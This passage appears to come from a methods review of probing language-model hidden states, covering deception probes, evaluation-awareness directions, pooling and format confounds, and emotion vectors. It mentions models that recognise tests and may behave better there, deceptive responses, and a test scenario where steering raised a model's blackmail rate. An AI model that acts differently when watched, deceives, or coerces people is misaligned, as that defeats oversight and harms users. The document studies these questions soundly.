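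We can't learn much about a model's own intentions from these results, because the small models were given responses that Apollo had already collected. The probe therefore measured how they represent deception in text they didn't write. The effect may also not be general, since the template barely changed the AUROC on Gemma 2 9B under whole-response pooling. But the experiment does show that reporting a linear probe's AUROC as 0.22 is incomplete without specifying which tokens were used.

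### What a null result at one position leaves open

A model shows evaluation awareness if it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Developers worry about this because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looks for the distinction in the hidden states of six open models, reusing 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). The prompts in each pair differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The paper computes a direction for each layer as the difference between the two versions' mean hidden states at the last token of the prompt.

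They tested the direction on 100 real conversations from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and repeated the test with ten random draws. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. That layer was well inside the network in five of the six models (two Qwen3, two Olmo3 and one Gemma 4). In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC reached about 0.8 in the first few layers and stayed near 0.5 in the rest.

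In the middle layers of Nemotron, probing at the last token did not distinguish benchmark prompts from real conversations. Averaging over all the tokens of the prompt gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. The two groups were therefore distinguishable there, but the direction tended to rank them in reverse, scoring the benchmark prompts as more like ordinary use than the real conversations were.

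Heidari and colleagues conclude that this separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark. A threshold set on two other benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of common misconceptions, gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. This makes it hard to call the averaged signal evaluation awareness, because a direction that represents "this is a test" should put all three benchmarks on the same side. MASK prompts often ask the model to play a role, such as a shop manager answering a customer, and may resemble ordinary conversation more than a mathematics problem does. Averaging therefore recovers a difference between the two sources that the last token misses in these layers, but that difference is probably not evaluation awareness.

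There are several reasons why a score near 0.5 at one position doesn't show that the model lacks the information:

- The information may be at other tokens. Later layers can still draw on it there through attention, so the last token need not hold it at every depth.
- It may lie along another direction. The 16 pairs fix the direction in advance, and a probe trained on WildChat and MASK themselves might well separate them at the very same token.
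- Opposite effects may cancel. If half of the test prompts score above the conversations and half below, the AUROC is 0.5 even though every prompt is distinguishable.

The third possibility is realistic for Nemotron, because a test set that mixed MASK with the other two benchmarks could have hidden the averaged signal completely.

A null result is more convincing if it holds at several positions, but the score must also be able to rise. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe predicts which responses mention being tested. They had GPT-5.4 rate 3,000 responses per model and correlated the ratings with the probe's scores. At the last token of the prompt, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model. At the last token of the response, the correlation was again close to the values for random directions.

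However, most models almost never mention being tested. For Qwen3-32B, 5.3 per cent of responses were rated above zero. If a fraction p of responses is rated above zero, a probe that ranks them all perfectly reaches a rank correlation of only √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.39 here. The observed maximum of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, which doesn't look like a null result. The evidence is weaker, though, because random directions reached a correlation of up to 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67. For Nemotron, only 0.17 per cent of responses were rated above zero, so even perfect prediction would give a correlation of about 0.07, and the experiment could hardly have found a connection at any position.

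### When an average gains and when it dilutes

Whether averaging helps depends mainly on how many tokens carry the signal. Suppose that a text has T tokens, that the probe's scores for the two classes differ by δ at k of them and not at all at the others, and that each token's score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. At a single informative token, the ratio of signal to noise is δ/σ. In the average, the signal is kδ/T and the noise is σ/√T, so the ratio is

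(k/√T) · (δ/σ)

If k of the T tokens in a response carry the signal, the average has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than a single token that carries it when k is greater than √T. In a response of 100 tokens, more than 10 must carry the signal. If all of them do, the ratio is ten times as high, and if only one does, it is a tenth as high. These figures assume that the noise is independent across tokens. Real tokens share much of their context, so their noise is correlated and averaging helps less.

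Attention-weighted pooling tries to find the informative tokens. It adds a second list of weights, q, and gives the state h_t at token t the share

a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

The pooled state is the sum of a_t h_t over all tokens. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is the ordinary average. If q is large, nearly all the weight falls on the token with the highest q·h_t. Training can therefore produce anything between an average and a single token.

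This flexibility is a drawback when the format varies. If the training responses all have an answer tag, q may put most of the weight on the tag. In a dialogue without tags, the shares must still add up to 1, so the weight moves to whichever tokens score highest. The method also has about twice as many parameters to fit as an ordinary linear probe, which matters with only 287 training examples.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that averaging a model's states across tokens worked better than attention or max pooling, at least for text the model generates. They tested this by measuring how well the states aligned with image vectors, rather than by training a probe. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and recorded its final-layer states while it generated 128 tokens. They turned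 the matching images into vectors with DINOv2, a model trained only on images. Then they built a table of similarities between every pair of captions and another between every pair of images. The alignment score is roughly the cosine between these tables after centring, so it is high if captions of similar images have similar states.

The average over the generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single generated token. The average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no higher than single tokens near the end of the prompt. This fits the causal mask, because early prompt tokens can attend to little of the caption, while every generated token can attend to all of it. Wang and colleagues also split each generation into thirds, and mixtures of the thirds aligned better than any single third. They found the same for mathematics problems, science questions and protein names, with worked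 solutions or protein structures in place of the images.

Averaging could raise the alignment score just by smoothing out noise. To test this, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the averaged states 100 times and recomputed the score. With the correct images, the noisy versions scored lower than the original average. When they shuffled the images so that they no longer matched the captions, the average lost its advantage. They conclude that lower variance alone cannot explain the gain.

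The test rules out one version of that explanation, in which averages align better with anything, related or not. It doesn't rule out the more ordinary version, in which every generated token carries the same information about the scene plus its own noise. Averaging would then produce the observed pattern. It would remove noise and raise the score for correct pairs, but not for shuffled pairs, which have no signal to recover.

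The better evidence that tokens carry different information comes from images with separate captions for three regions. A mixture of the states for the three captions aligned better with the whole image than the states for any single caption. But those captions differ in content by design, and the tokens of one generation may not differ in that way. Mixing three generations from the same prompt also helped, which would be expected if mixing reduces noise.

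Two of their other results are relevant to probes for deception. Inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a response sharply raised alignment at those tokens, although the phrase has nothing to do with the image. A token's wording therefore doesn't reliably indicate what its state contains. When Qwen3 processed text written by another model, OLMo3, averaging over more tokens first raised alignment and then lowered it. In the forum experiment, small models also read responses they hadn't written, so the advantage of averaging over generated tokens may not apply there.

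### One repeated word, two prediction slots

The position can even reverse the effect of an experimental change when the model and the preceding words are identical. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a word up to 30 times and measured the probability that the model would predict the same word again. This is a test of the model's output, so it involves no trained probe. In the adjacent condition, the prediction slot comes straight after the repetitions:

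apple apple apple ___

In the displaced condition, a new sentence comes between them:

apple apple apple. The word I keep thinking about is ___

The probability in the adjacent slot rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies in all three models tested. In the displaced slot, it typically rose and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability there was 0.223 after 3 copies and 0.065 after 30. For ModernBERT-base, a model that fills in masked words, it fell from 0.668 to 0.372 over the same range. Depending on the slot, a researcher who measured only one might conclude that repetition strengthens or weakens a word's influence.

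Wang reports that the fall is statistically reliable in all 13 models and in all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence tested outside English. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because random variation alone makes the average score positive. For each word, the score is the highest probability at any number of copies minus the probability at 30, divided by the highest probability, so it can never be negative. SmolLM2-1.7B scores 0.138 even though its average curve peaks at 30 copies.

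The average curves are better evidence. They start to fall before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of the 42 other combinations. Comparing 3 copies with 30 gives a more mixed result. Of four models, two assigned the word a clearly higher probability after 3 copies than after 30, one showed no clear difference, and OLMo-2-7B, whose curve peaks at 10 copies, assigned it a lower probability after 3.

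In the same experiment, the share of the displaced slot's attention that went to the repeated block in the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from about 0.11 at 3 copies to 0.47 at 30, while the probability of the word fell. So the attention weight from a position to a word does not measure how strongly the word influences the prediction there. Attention weights would be equally weak evidence about which tokens to probe.

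### Format reaches the last token

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt may still detect the task's format, even if every prompt ends with the same words. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks, intended to test deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). Every prompt ended with the same request for reasoning and an answer. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last input token identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy.

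Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, as expected at a token whose text is the same in every prompt. By layer 32, the state contained enough information to tell the benchmarks apart. But each type of reasoning came from just one benchmark, so each reasoning label also identified a benchmark. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting vocabulary, layout or topic.

As a control, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy then fell to about 33.5 per cent, barely above chance (33.3 per cent). They conclude that format explains all of the original result.

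However, the fall to chance was almost inevitable. The control predicts each state from its source, which means predicting the source's average state, and then subtracts that prediction. If deduction tasks average 8 on some dimension and induction tasks average 2, the control subtracts 8 from the former and 2 from the latter, so both now average 0. This removes the gap whether it came from punctuation or from a real difference in reasoning. The slope of a logistic probe's training loss at zero weights is proportional to the differences between the class averages. When those averages are equal, zero weights are the best solution, and the probe can't separate the classes.

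They concede in their limitations section that the control may remove real signal along with format, and they suggest removing only the number of options and the response length, a test they left for later work. But they ran the probe on the two benchmarks with four answer options and it remained nearly perfect, so the number of options can't fully explain the result. The wording, the topic or the reasoning itself could. The 100 per cent still isn't evidence for separate kinds of reasoning, but the reason is the choice of data, not the fall to 33.5.

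### Separating context from layout

A better control varies the format independently of the concept. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B, using the last token throughout. Earlier probes compared benchmark questions with ordinary user requests, which differ in layout as well as in purpose. The new design adds opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday dialogues, and user requests that another model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

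The standard probe trained only on the usual two groups. The paired probe trained on all four, with its test examples held back. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark layout | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual layout | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use, casual layout | 0.0 | 0.0 |
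| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | 94.5 | 7.2 |

For the standard probe, changing from casual to benchmark layout raises the percentage by about 97 points on average, and changing from ordinary use to evaluation raises it by about 2. For the paired probe, the change in layout raises it by about 3 points on average and the change in purpose by about 96. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without a benchmark layout left the standard probe's percentage at about 0, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formality.

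Small details of the rewriting also mattered. Some of the first rewrites accidentally included an answer or an answer field, and the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation. After Devbunova removed them, the figure rose to 94 to 95 per cent. An answer field usually comes at the end of a question, which would put it at the readout position.

The evidence that the standard probe fails is convincing. The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because each group of prompts still comes from its own source. The casual evaluation prompts are single lines of everyday dialogue, with no sign that they come from a benchmark. Yet the paired probe classified all of them as evaluation, so it may have detected the style of the collection they came from.

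A linear probe can separate two of the four groups from the other two even if the model has no general direction for evaluation. In a space of thousands of dimensions, four group averages will rarely lie in one plane, and when they don't, a flat boundary can divide them into any two pairs. The paired probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation. Training it on three of the groups and testing it on the fourth would be more informative than using a random split of all four.

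A change in text format can also reverse a probe's ranking, regardless of readout position. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to distinguish German newspaper texts written by people from AI versions, then applied them unchanged to short chat messages. In two Gemma 3 models and their post-trained versions, the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like. The median result corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.37, both at the last token of the prompt and for the average over the text. Changing the pooling rule would not have helped, because properties that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat.

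The information was present in both kinds of text. A probe trained on chats had a median AUROC of about 0.83 on them, and a classifier using only word frequencies reached about 0.89. Probes trained on chats also transferred weakly to newspapers in the correct direction, with an AUROC of roughly 0.60 to 0.73. A reversed score like the one in the forum experiment may therefore come from a cue that means different things in two kinds of text, and reading the probe at a token where the score looks better would not remove that cue.

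### Crossing position with format

An experiment that separates the explanations needs honest and deceptive responses in both formats, free dialogue and multiple choice. For each readout position, the researcher trains one probe on the dialogues and another on the multiple-choice responses, and tests each on new examples in both formats. Every test uses a single format, so layout alone cannot separate honest from deceptive responses. The pattern of AUROC scores then distinguishes four cases:

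| Same format in training and test | Other format in test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A direction for deception common to both formats |
| High | Near 0.5 | Different cues in each format |
| High | Well below 0.5 | A cue that changes its meaning with the format |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No linear signal for deception at this position |

The first row shows the pattern to expect if the probe detects the concept. The last row shows the pattern to expect if an earlier probe succeeded only because its deceptive examples also had a different format. A researcher can confirm this by training a probe on the original, confounded data and testing it on honest responses written in the format of the deceptive ones. If the probe classifies them as deceptive, much as the standard evaluation probe misclassified rewritten user requests, it is detecting the format.

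AUROC computed within one format doesn't show whether a threshold will work in another. Suppose a probe separates honest from deceptive responses equally well in dialogues and multiple-choice questions, but the average scores for honest and deceptive responses are 0 and 2 in dialogues and 5 and 7 in multiple choice. A threshold of 1 set on the dialogues would flag almost every multiple-choice response. Reporting the four averages alongside the AUROC would show that the probe detects format as well as deception, since deception raises the score by 2 and the multiple-choice format raises it by 5.

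The last token and the average can match different rows. If the last token matches the first row and the average matches the last, the common signal is probably concentrated near the end and the average dilutes it. The reverse suggests a signal spread over many tokens. If the last token matches the first row and the average matches the third, the average includes tokens whose cues change with the format. The forum experiment trained only on dialogue and tested only on multiple choice, so it couldn't distinguish a missing signal from one that didn't transfer.

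Researchers should also test each probe on states from the other position, to separate the effect of the probe's weights from the effect of the tokens it reads. They should choose the positions before seeing the test results, since a search over many tokens will find a good score somewhere by chance. They could also predict the state at the readout token from the preceding state, as in the carry-over map for nouns and verbs, and compare the prediction with the actual state. This would help show whether the signal arose at that token or carried over from earlier text.

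Writing the responses is the hardest part, because converting a dialogue into a multiple-choice answer changes some of its content and, as the fixed template shows, can easily remove the evidence of deception. Rewriting only some of the groups adds another confound, because the probe can then detect the rewriting model's style. It would be safer to have one model write all four versions from the same facts, and then have readers check that the deceptive versions are still deceptive. Topics also need to be balanced, with each question appearing with both an honest and a deceptive answer. Ending every response with the same neutral sentence would make the last token identical in all four groups, although the hidden state at that token could still encode the format of the preceding text.

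## Where emotion vectors are measured in a conversation

In a chat transcript, the colon after the word "Assistant" is the same token in every conversation, so differences between its hidden states must come from the preceding context. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used this colon as the readout position for many of their tests of how the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion. Their vectors for emotions such as "afraid" and "loving" gave quite different scores at the colon than at a full stop a few tokens earlier, in the user's message.

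### Building a vector from 1,200 stories

For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence. They averaged the hidden states within each story from the 50th token on, then averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion. Each emotion's vector v is the difference between that emotion's mean and the mean over all the emotions.

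They then removed from v the main directions in which hidden states vary on emotionally neutral dialogues, taking as many principal components as it took to explain half the variance. If p is a unit vector along one of these directions, removing it gives v − (v·p)p, which is perpendicular to p. Most of their results use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Each step controls for a different confound. The stories for every emotion cover the same topics, so the vector for "sad" can't simply represent eviction notices or rejected manuscripts. The story prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, which keeps the hidden state at the word "sad" from dominating the average. Starting at the 50th token leaves out the opening, which may not yet show what the character feels. Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever all the stories share, including Claude's style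 of fiction. The neutral dialogues help remove variation unrelated to emotion, presumably including formatting and word frequency. Sofroniew and colleagues report that this step reduced token-to-token fluctuations but that their main findings hold without it.

None of these steps removes the vocabulary associated with an emotion. In the published samples, nervous characters repeatedly wipe their sweaty palms and angry ones rip up letters and folders. The vector for "nervous" may therefore partly represent words such as "palms".

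The vectors also come from averages over stories, while the tests apply them to single tokens in a conversation, so the position changes between construction and use. Steering with the vectors can change what the model does. In one test scenario, adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. But Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the test, so this result doesn't show which tokens matter.

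### What the correlations of 0.87 and 0.59 compare

An early test used twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has just died. The vectors for the implied emotions scored high at the colon before the model's reply. But a sympathetic reply to a grieving user is likely to be sad too, so the score could reflect either the user's emotion or the tone of the reply.

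They then wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a colleague recommended. All eight end with "What do you think?". Scores at a full stop near the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores at the colon.

They then had the model write the first 20 tokens of a reply to each message and averaged each vector's score over those tokens. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores at the colon and 0.59 with the scores at the full stop. Both figures measure how well an earlier score predicts the same vectors' scores during the reply, not how accurately either position identifies the user's emotion.

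The three correlations are very unlikely to describe the same set of scores. If they did, a weighted sum of the scores at the full stop and the colon would explain at least 98 per cent of the variance in the reply averages, even allowing for rounding, which is implausibly high for a reply the model has yet to write. The 0.11 figure probably comes from a different selection of vectors, so it is unsafe to combine it with the other two.

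The full stop comes before "What do you think?", so it isn't the last token of the user's turn, although a figure caption in the paper calls it that, and its hidden state can't depend on the question. Some of the gap between 0.59 and 0.87 may come from the question rather than from the change of speaker. Measuring at the question mark as well would show how much.

The 0.87 correlation may be inflated too. The "loving" vector scored higher at the colon than in the user's turn for all eight messages, so the assistant's turn seems to have a typical emotional profile. If "loving" scored 3 and "angry" scored −3 at every colon and in every reply, a correlation pooled over vectors and messages would be 1, even though scores at the colon would not predict how one reply differs from another. Subtracting each vector's mean over the eight messages, separately at each position, would remove this profile.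 The sample is also only eight conversations, however many vectors are used.

### The user's emotion or the tone of the reply

Pairs of messages that differ in a single word provide better evidence, because a profile common to all assistant turns cancels out. In one pair, the user feels "really great" after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector scored higher for the larger dose, which is life-threatening, and the difference was greatest at the colon. In another pair, a couple's marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The "happy" vector scored substantially higher at the colon in the good version. The colon's hidden state therefore contains information about the particular message.

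In the Tylenol pair, the "terrified" score also rose in the user's turn, even though the user is delighted, so a score there need not reflect the user's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the rise as an assessment of the situation. More generally, they think the vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the current and upcoming text, rather than a lasting state of any one character.

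Another set of vectors was built from dialogues in which the human and the assistant had independently assigned emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and nearly perpendicular to the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. The vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker than to those for the other speaker. A low "afraid" score at the colon therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information that the user is afraid, which may lie along the other-speaker vector.

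The right readout position depends on what a researcher wants to measure. A researcher can predict the tone of a reply by applying the story vectors at the colon. To find the user's emotion, it makes more sense to apply them to the user's words, or to apply an other-speaker vector during the assistant's turn.

The score at the colon can't explain why replies to the same prompt differ, because the hidden state there is fixed before the reply begins. Sofroniew and colleagues tested six versions of a blackmail scenario with 50 replies each. The "desperate" vector tended to score higher at the colon in versions that led to more blackmail. But within each version, all 50 replies had the same score at the colon, whether or not they included blackmail.

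### A failed test on a base model

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied the method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, which was trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 with the same prompt. In a sample of 300, Hollowell judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, and none contained the banned word. The analysis used layer 31 of 46, again about two thirds of the way through the model. The similarities among the emotion vectors largely matched those in Claude.

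The test on user messages failed, however. Hollowell applied the vectors at the last token of the user's turn in twelve scenarios, and the intended emotion never had the highest raw score. Hollowell partly blames the readout position, calling it weak because the original correlation was 0.59. But that correlation was measured at a full stop before the final question, and it shows how well the scores predict a reply. Hollowell was looking for the emotion expressed in the message itself, and the user's turn may well be the better place to measure that.

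The scoring rule is a more likely cause. Some vectors scored much higher than others on every message. If "lonely" scores 5 on every message, while "afraid" scores 0 on most and 3 on one about a break-in, "lonely" still ranks above "afraid" on the break-in message. Hollowell corrected for this by subtracting each vector's mean score over the twelve scenarios. The intended emotion then ranked in the top 15 of 171 in all twelve scenarios, compared with about one expected by chance.

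Hollowell introduced this correction after the first test failed, and therefore treats the result as a clue rather than a finding. The effect of position in Gemma remains untested. It could be tested without an assistant model, because a base model can also process a transcript with the labels "Human" and "Assistant". Sofroniew and colleagues used such transcripts with Claude's base model.

### Why the highest-scoring token is weak evidence

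Researchers often interpret a vector by looking at the text where it scores highest. Hollowell ran the 171 vectors over 47,274 documents containing 25 million tokens and found the highest-scoring token for each vector. For 90 vectors, or 52.6 per cent, that token was a number, a punctuation mark or other symbol, whitespace, or a function word. The true share of irrelevant tokens may be higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other 81 fitted their emotions.

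Many of these peaks have little to do with a particular emotion. For 36 vectors, the peak was the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which replaces a person's name in a collection of chat logs. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document. Hollowell gives "NAME_1 was overjoyed" as an example of such a passage. The digit comes before "overjoyed", so under a causal mask that word can't have raised the digit's score, which must come from earlier text or the placeholder itself.

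Hollowell also looked at the 20 highest-scoring documents for each vector. Of these 3,420 documents, 148 contained the emotion word, and the peak was on that word in 9 of the 148 (6.1 per cent). The stories used to build the vectors didn't contain the word, so there is little reason to expect a peak there. The rate is still roughly 70 times what chance would give. The top-scoring documents average about 1,150 tokens, so a token picked at random would match a single occurrence of the word about 0.09 per cent of the time.

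A vector built from averages can detect emotional passages well and still give its highest scores to irrelevant tokens. Suppose a corpus contains 250,000 words from emotional passages, whose scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and 250,000 digits, whose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 250,000 lies about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. The top digit then scores about 9.2 and the top word from an emotional passage about 6.6, although digits score 2 points lower on average. Averaging the scores of 100 tokens of each kind would almost always rank the words from emotional passages higher.

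In real hidden states, random directions also peaked on tokens such as numbers and punctuation, and did so more often than the emotion vectors (66.0 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent). Much of the effect therefore comes from the hidden states having extreme values at these tokens.

A peak on punctuation is not necessarily an error, since Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that language models partly summarise the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and names. Hollowell's classification would count the colon after "Assistant" as non-conceptual, yet its scores were the better predictor of Claude's replies. To test whether the model uses the information at such tokens, Hollowell proposes removing the emotion directions only there and checking whether the output changes.

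Whole passages are better evidence than single tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character hides it. It identified the right one of 15 emotions in 39 to 83 per cent of test examples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 per cent by chance. But its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and the top-scoring passages had little emotional content, so they rejected the probe, suspecting that it had fitted quirks of the training data.

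Hollowell's vectors did better on both measures. Their top passages were mostly emotional, and each vector's average on its own stories was at least one standard deviation above its average on ordinary text. That gap is less informative than it looks, because Hollowell built the vectors from those same stories. Comparing them with new stories about other emotions would be a stricter test, since it would also rule out a general difference between fiction and ordinary text as the explanation.

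### How much the words alone provide

To find out how much of the result comes from vocabulary, Hollowell rebuilt the vectors without running any of the model's layers. Each token in the stories contributed only its input vector, as in Barenholtz's control for place names. Hollowell kept the rest of the procedure the same, including averaging from the 50th token on.

Hollowell compared both sets of vectors with human ratings of 45 emotions for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). The table gives the correlation of valence with the vectors' first principal component and of arousal with their second:

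| Source of the vectors | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors, cleaned | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Layer 31, cleaned | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Input vectors, before cleaning | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Layer 31, before cleaning | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The words in the stories produce a moderate correlation with valence before the model has processed any context. This correlation must come from the vocabulary that accompanies pleasant and unpleasant emotions, because the stories were not allowed to use the emotion words themselves. The correlation with arousal depends much more on the model's layers.

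The data don't fully support Hollowell's conclusion that the network "has to build arousal for itself". The baseline covers only one axis, and the input vectors may contain information about arousal along others. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only 45 emotions. The approximate 95 per cent intervals are 0.22 to 0.68 for the valence correlation of 0.48, and −0.12 to 0.45 for the arousal correlation of 0.18.

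In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), Hollowell repeated the baseline on six Gemma 2 models. The correlations from cleaned input vectors were 0.48 to 0.51 for valence and 0.12 to 0.18 for arousal. All six models were tested with the same stories and human ratings, so the results are not independent confirmations. Cleaning mattered more than in the first study. Without it, the valence correlation was only 0.03 to 0.07 in the four smaller models, apparently because properties unrelated to emotion dominated the first component.

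The baseline shows that vocabulary affects the vectors, but it doesn't measure how much vocabulary contributes to a score at the colon. The hidden state there can carry information about individual words in the user's message, such as "fired" or "nervous", without reflecting the meaning of the whole message.

A direct test would be to average the input vectors of the user's message, score the average with the emotion vectors built from input vectors, and check how well that score predicts the tone of the reply. If it predicted the tone as well as the score at the colon does, there would be little evidence that the score at the colon reflects more than the words of the message. The Tylenol messages would be a hard case for this baseline because they differ only in a digit, and negation would be another. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar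 scores at the emotion word in early layers, but that the score for the negated version fell almost to zero in late layers.

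## Perfect separation when dimensions outnumber examples

Unlike an emotion vector built from averages, a trained linear probe has weights to fit, one per dimension. A hidden state often has more dimensions than a study has examples. The probe can then classify every training example correctly, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Cover published the standard result in 1965. Take p points in m dimensions, give each a random positive or negative label, and ask whether a flat boundary through the origin can put all the positive points on one side and all the negative ones on the other. The chance that it can is

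P(p, m) = 2^(1−p) × [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, m−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The points must be in general position, with no two on one line through the origin, no three on one plane through it, and so on up to m points. The count itself is much older. Cover and Efron credit it to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who later generalised it.

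For four points in two dimensions, the formula gives 2^(−3) × (1 + 3) = 0.5. Suppose the points lie at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees from the horizontal axis. A line through the origin can pass between these points at most once, so the labels, read in order of angle, can change at most once. The separable labellings are ++++, +++−, ++−−, +−−− and their four opposites, which makes 8 of the 16 possible labellings. A labelling such as +−+− changes three times, so no line through the origin can separate it.

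The formula also gives the chance that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most m − 1 heads. With 4,096 points in 4,096 dimensions, there are 4,095 tosses and the limit is 4,095 heads, so every labelling is separable. With 8,192 points, there are 8,191 tosses and the limit is still 4,095. Exactly half of the labellings are then separable, because half of all toss sequences have fewer heads than tails. The share drops sharply around this point, from 98 per cent at 8,000 points to 1 per cent at 8,400, by the approximation in the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*.

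A probe's constant b lets the boundary miss the origin and acts as one extra dimension, which raises the two thresholds to 4,097 and 8,194. Directions in which the hidden states barely vary still count as full dimensions, because stretching an axis doesn't affect whether a separating boundary exists. However, no probe can fit two examples with identical hidden states and opposite labels.

### Zero training errors in real hidden states

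Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, tested how often real hidden states are separable at each of 28 layers, using six collections of labelled text on subjects such as sarcasm and hate speech. A linear classifier made no training errors at 152 of the 168 combinations of collection and layer. The perceptron, a simpler algorithm, reached zero training errors at 144 of the 168 within 2,000 passes through the data.

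They call the check a diagnostic rather than a certificate because some of the fits hadn't converged. That caution applies only to the 16 failures, where the search may have stopped too early. A boundary with no errors proves that the examples are separable, so the true number of separable cases is at least 152.

How to interpret the number depends on how many training examples there were, which the appendix reporting the check doesn't include. If there were fewer examples than dimensions, we would expect them to be separable under any labels. If there were several times as many examples as dimensions, random labels would almost never be separable, so a perfect fit would be evidence of a real pattern.

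A perfect fit is a poor guide to performance on new examples, as two of the collections show. Cities, a set of true and false statements about cities, and HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech, were each separable at 26 of the 28 layers. On held-out examples, accuracy at the best layer ranged across six models from 98.8 to 99.9 per cent for Cities and from 74.1 to 79.0 per cent for HateXplain.

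When the training examples are separable, many directions fit them perfectly. The usual training loss has no minimum that would select one of them, because doubling all the weights of a perfect probe makes its predictions more confident and lowers the loss further. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, and its strength affects the result. For HateXplain in Llama 3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues reached a held-out accuracy of 69.8 per cent with a preset penalty and 77.0 per cent with one tuned on validation data. Tuning also made the direction more stable. When they repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the examples and retrained, the typical cosine between the resulting directions was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with the preset one.

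### Why held-out accuracy is different

Training doesn't use the test labels, so if the labels are random, each test prediction is right with probability 0.5, whether the probe has 4 weights or 4,096. When the labels are real, uninformative dimensions usually lower the expected test score, because they give the probe more ways to fit chance patterns in the training set.

This protection fails when test examples are near-copies of training examples. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probed the output layer of Pythia models, which has a row of weights for each token, to see whether the rows separate categories such as words for animals. With a random split, 37 per cent of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median accuracy over 35 categories from 0.874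 to 0.841. For nouns denoting relations, a category with only 24 tokens from 14 words, accuracy fell to 0.500, which means the probe had learned nothing about the category beyond the individual words.

Overlap in subjects between the training and test sets can also lower a probe's score. CounterFact is a collection of true and false statements about named subjects. If a subject's true statement is in the training set and its false one is in the test set, a probe that has memorised the subject will tend to give the wrong answer. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about a subject on the same side of the split, the average accuracy at the best layer rose from about 84 to 86 per cent for their own probe and from about 82 to 86 per cent for a more complex rival. The rival may have scored lower before the change because it had memorised more.

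### The best of 320 probes

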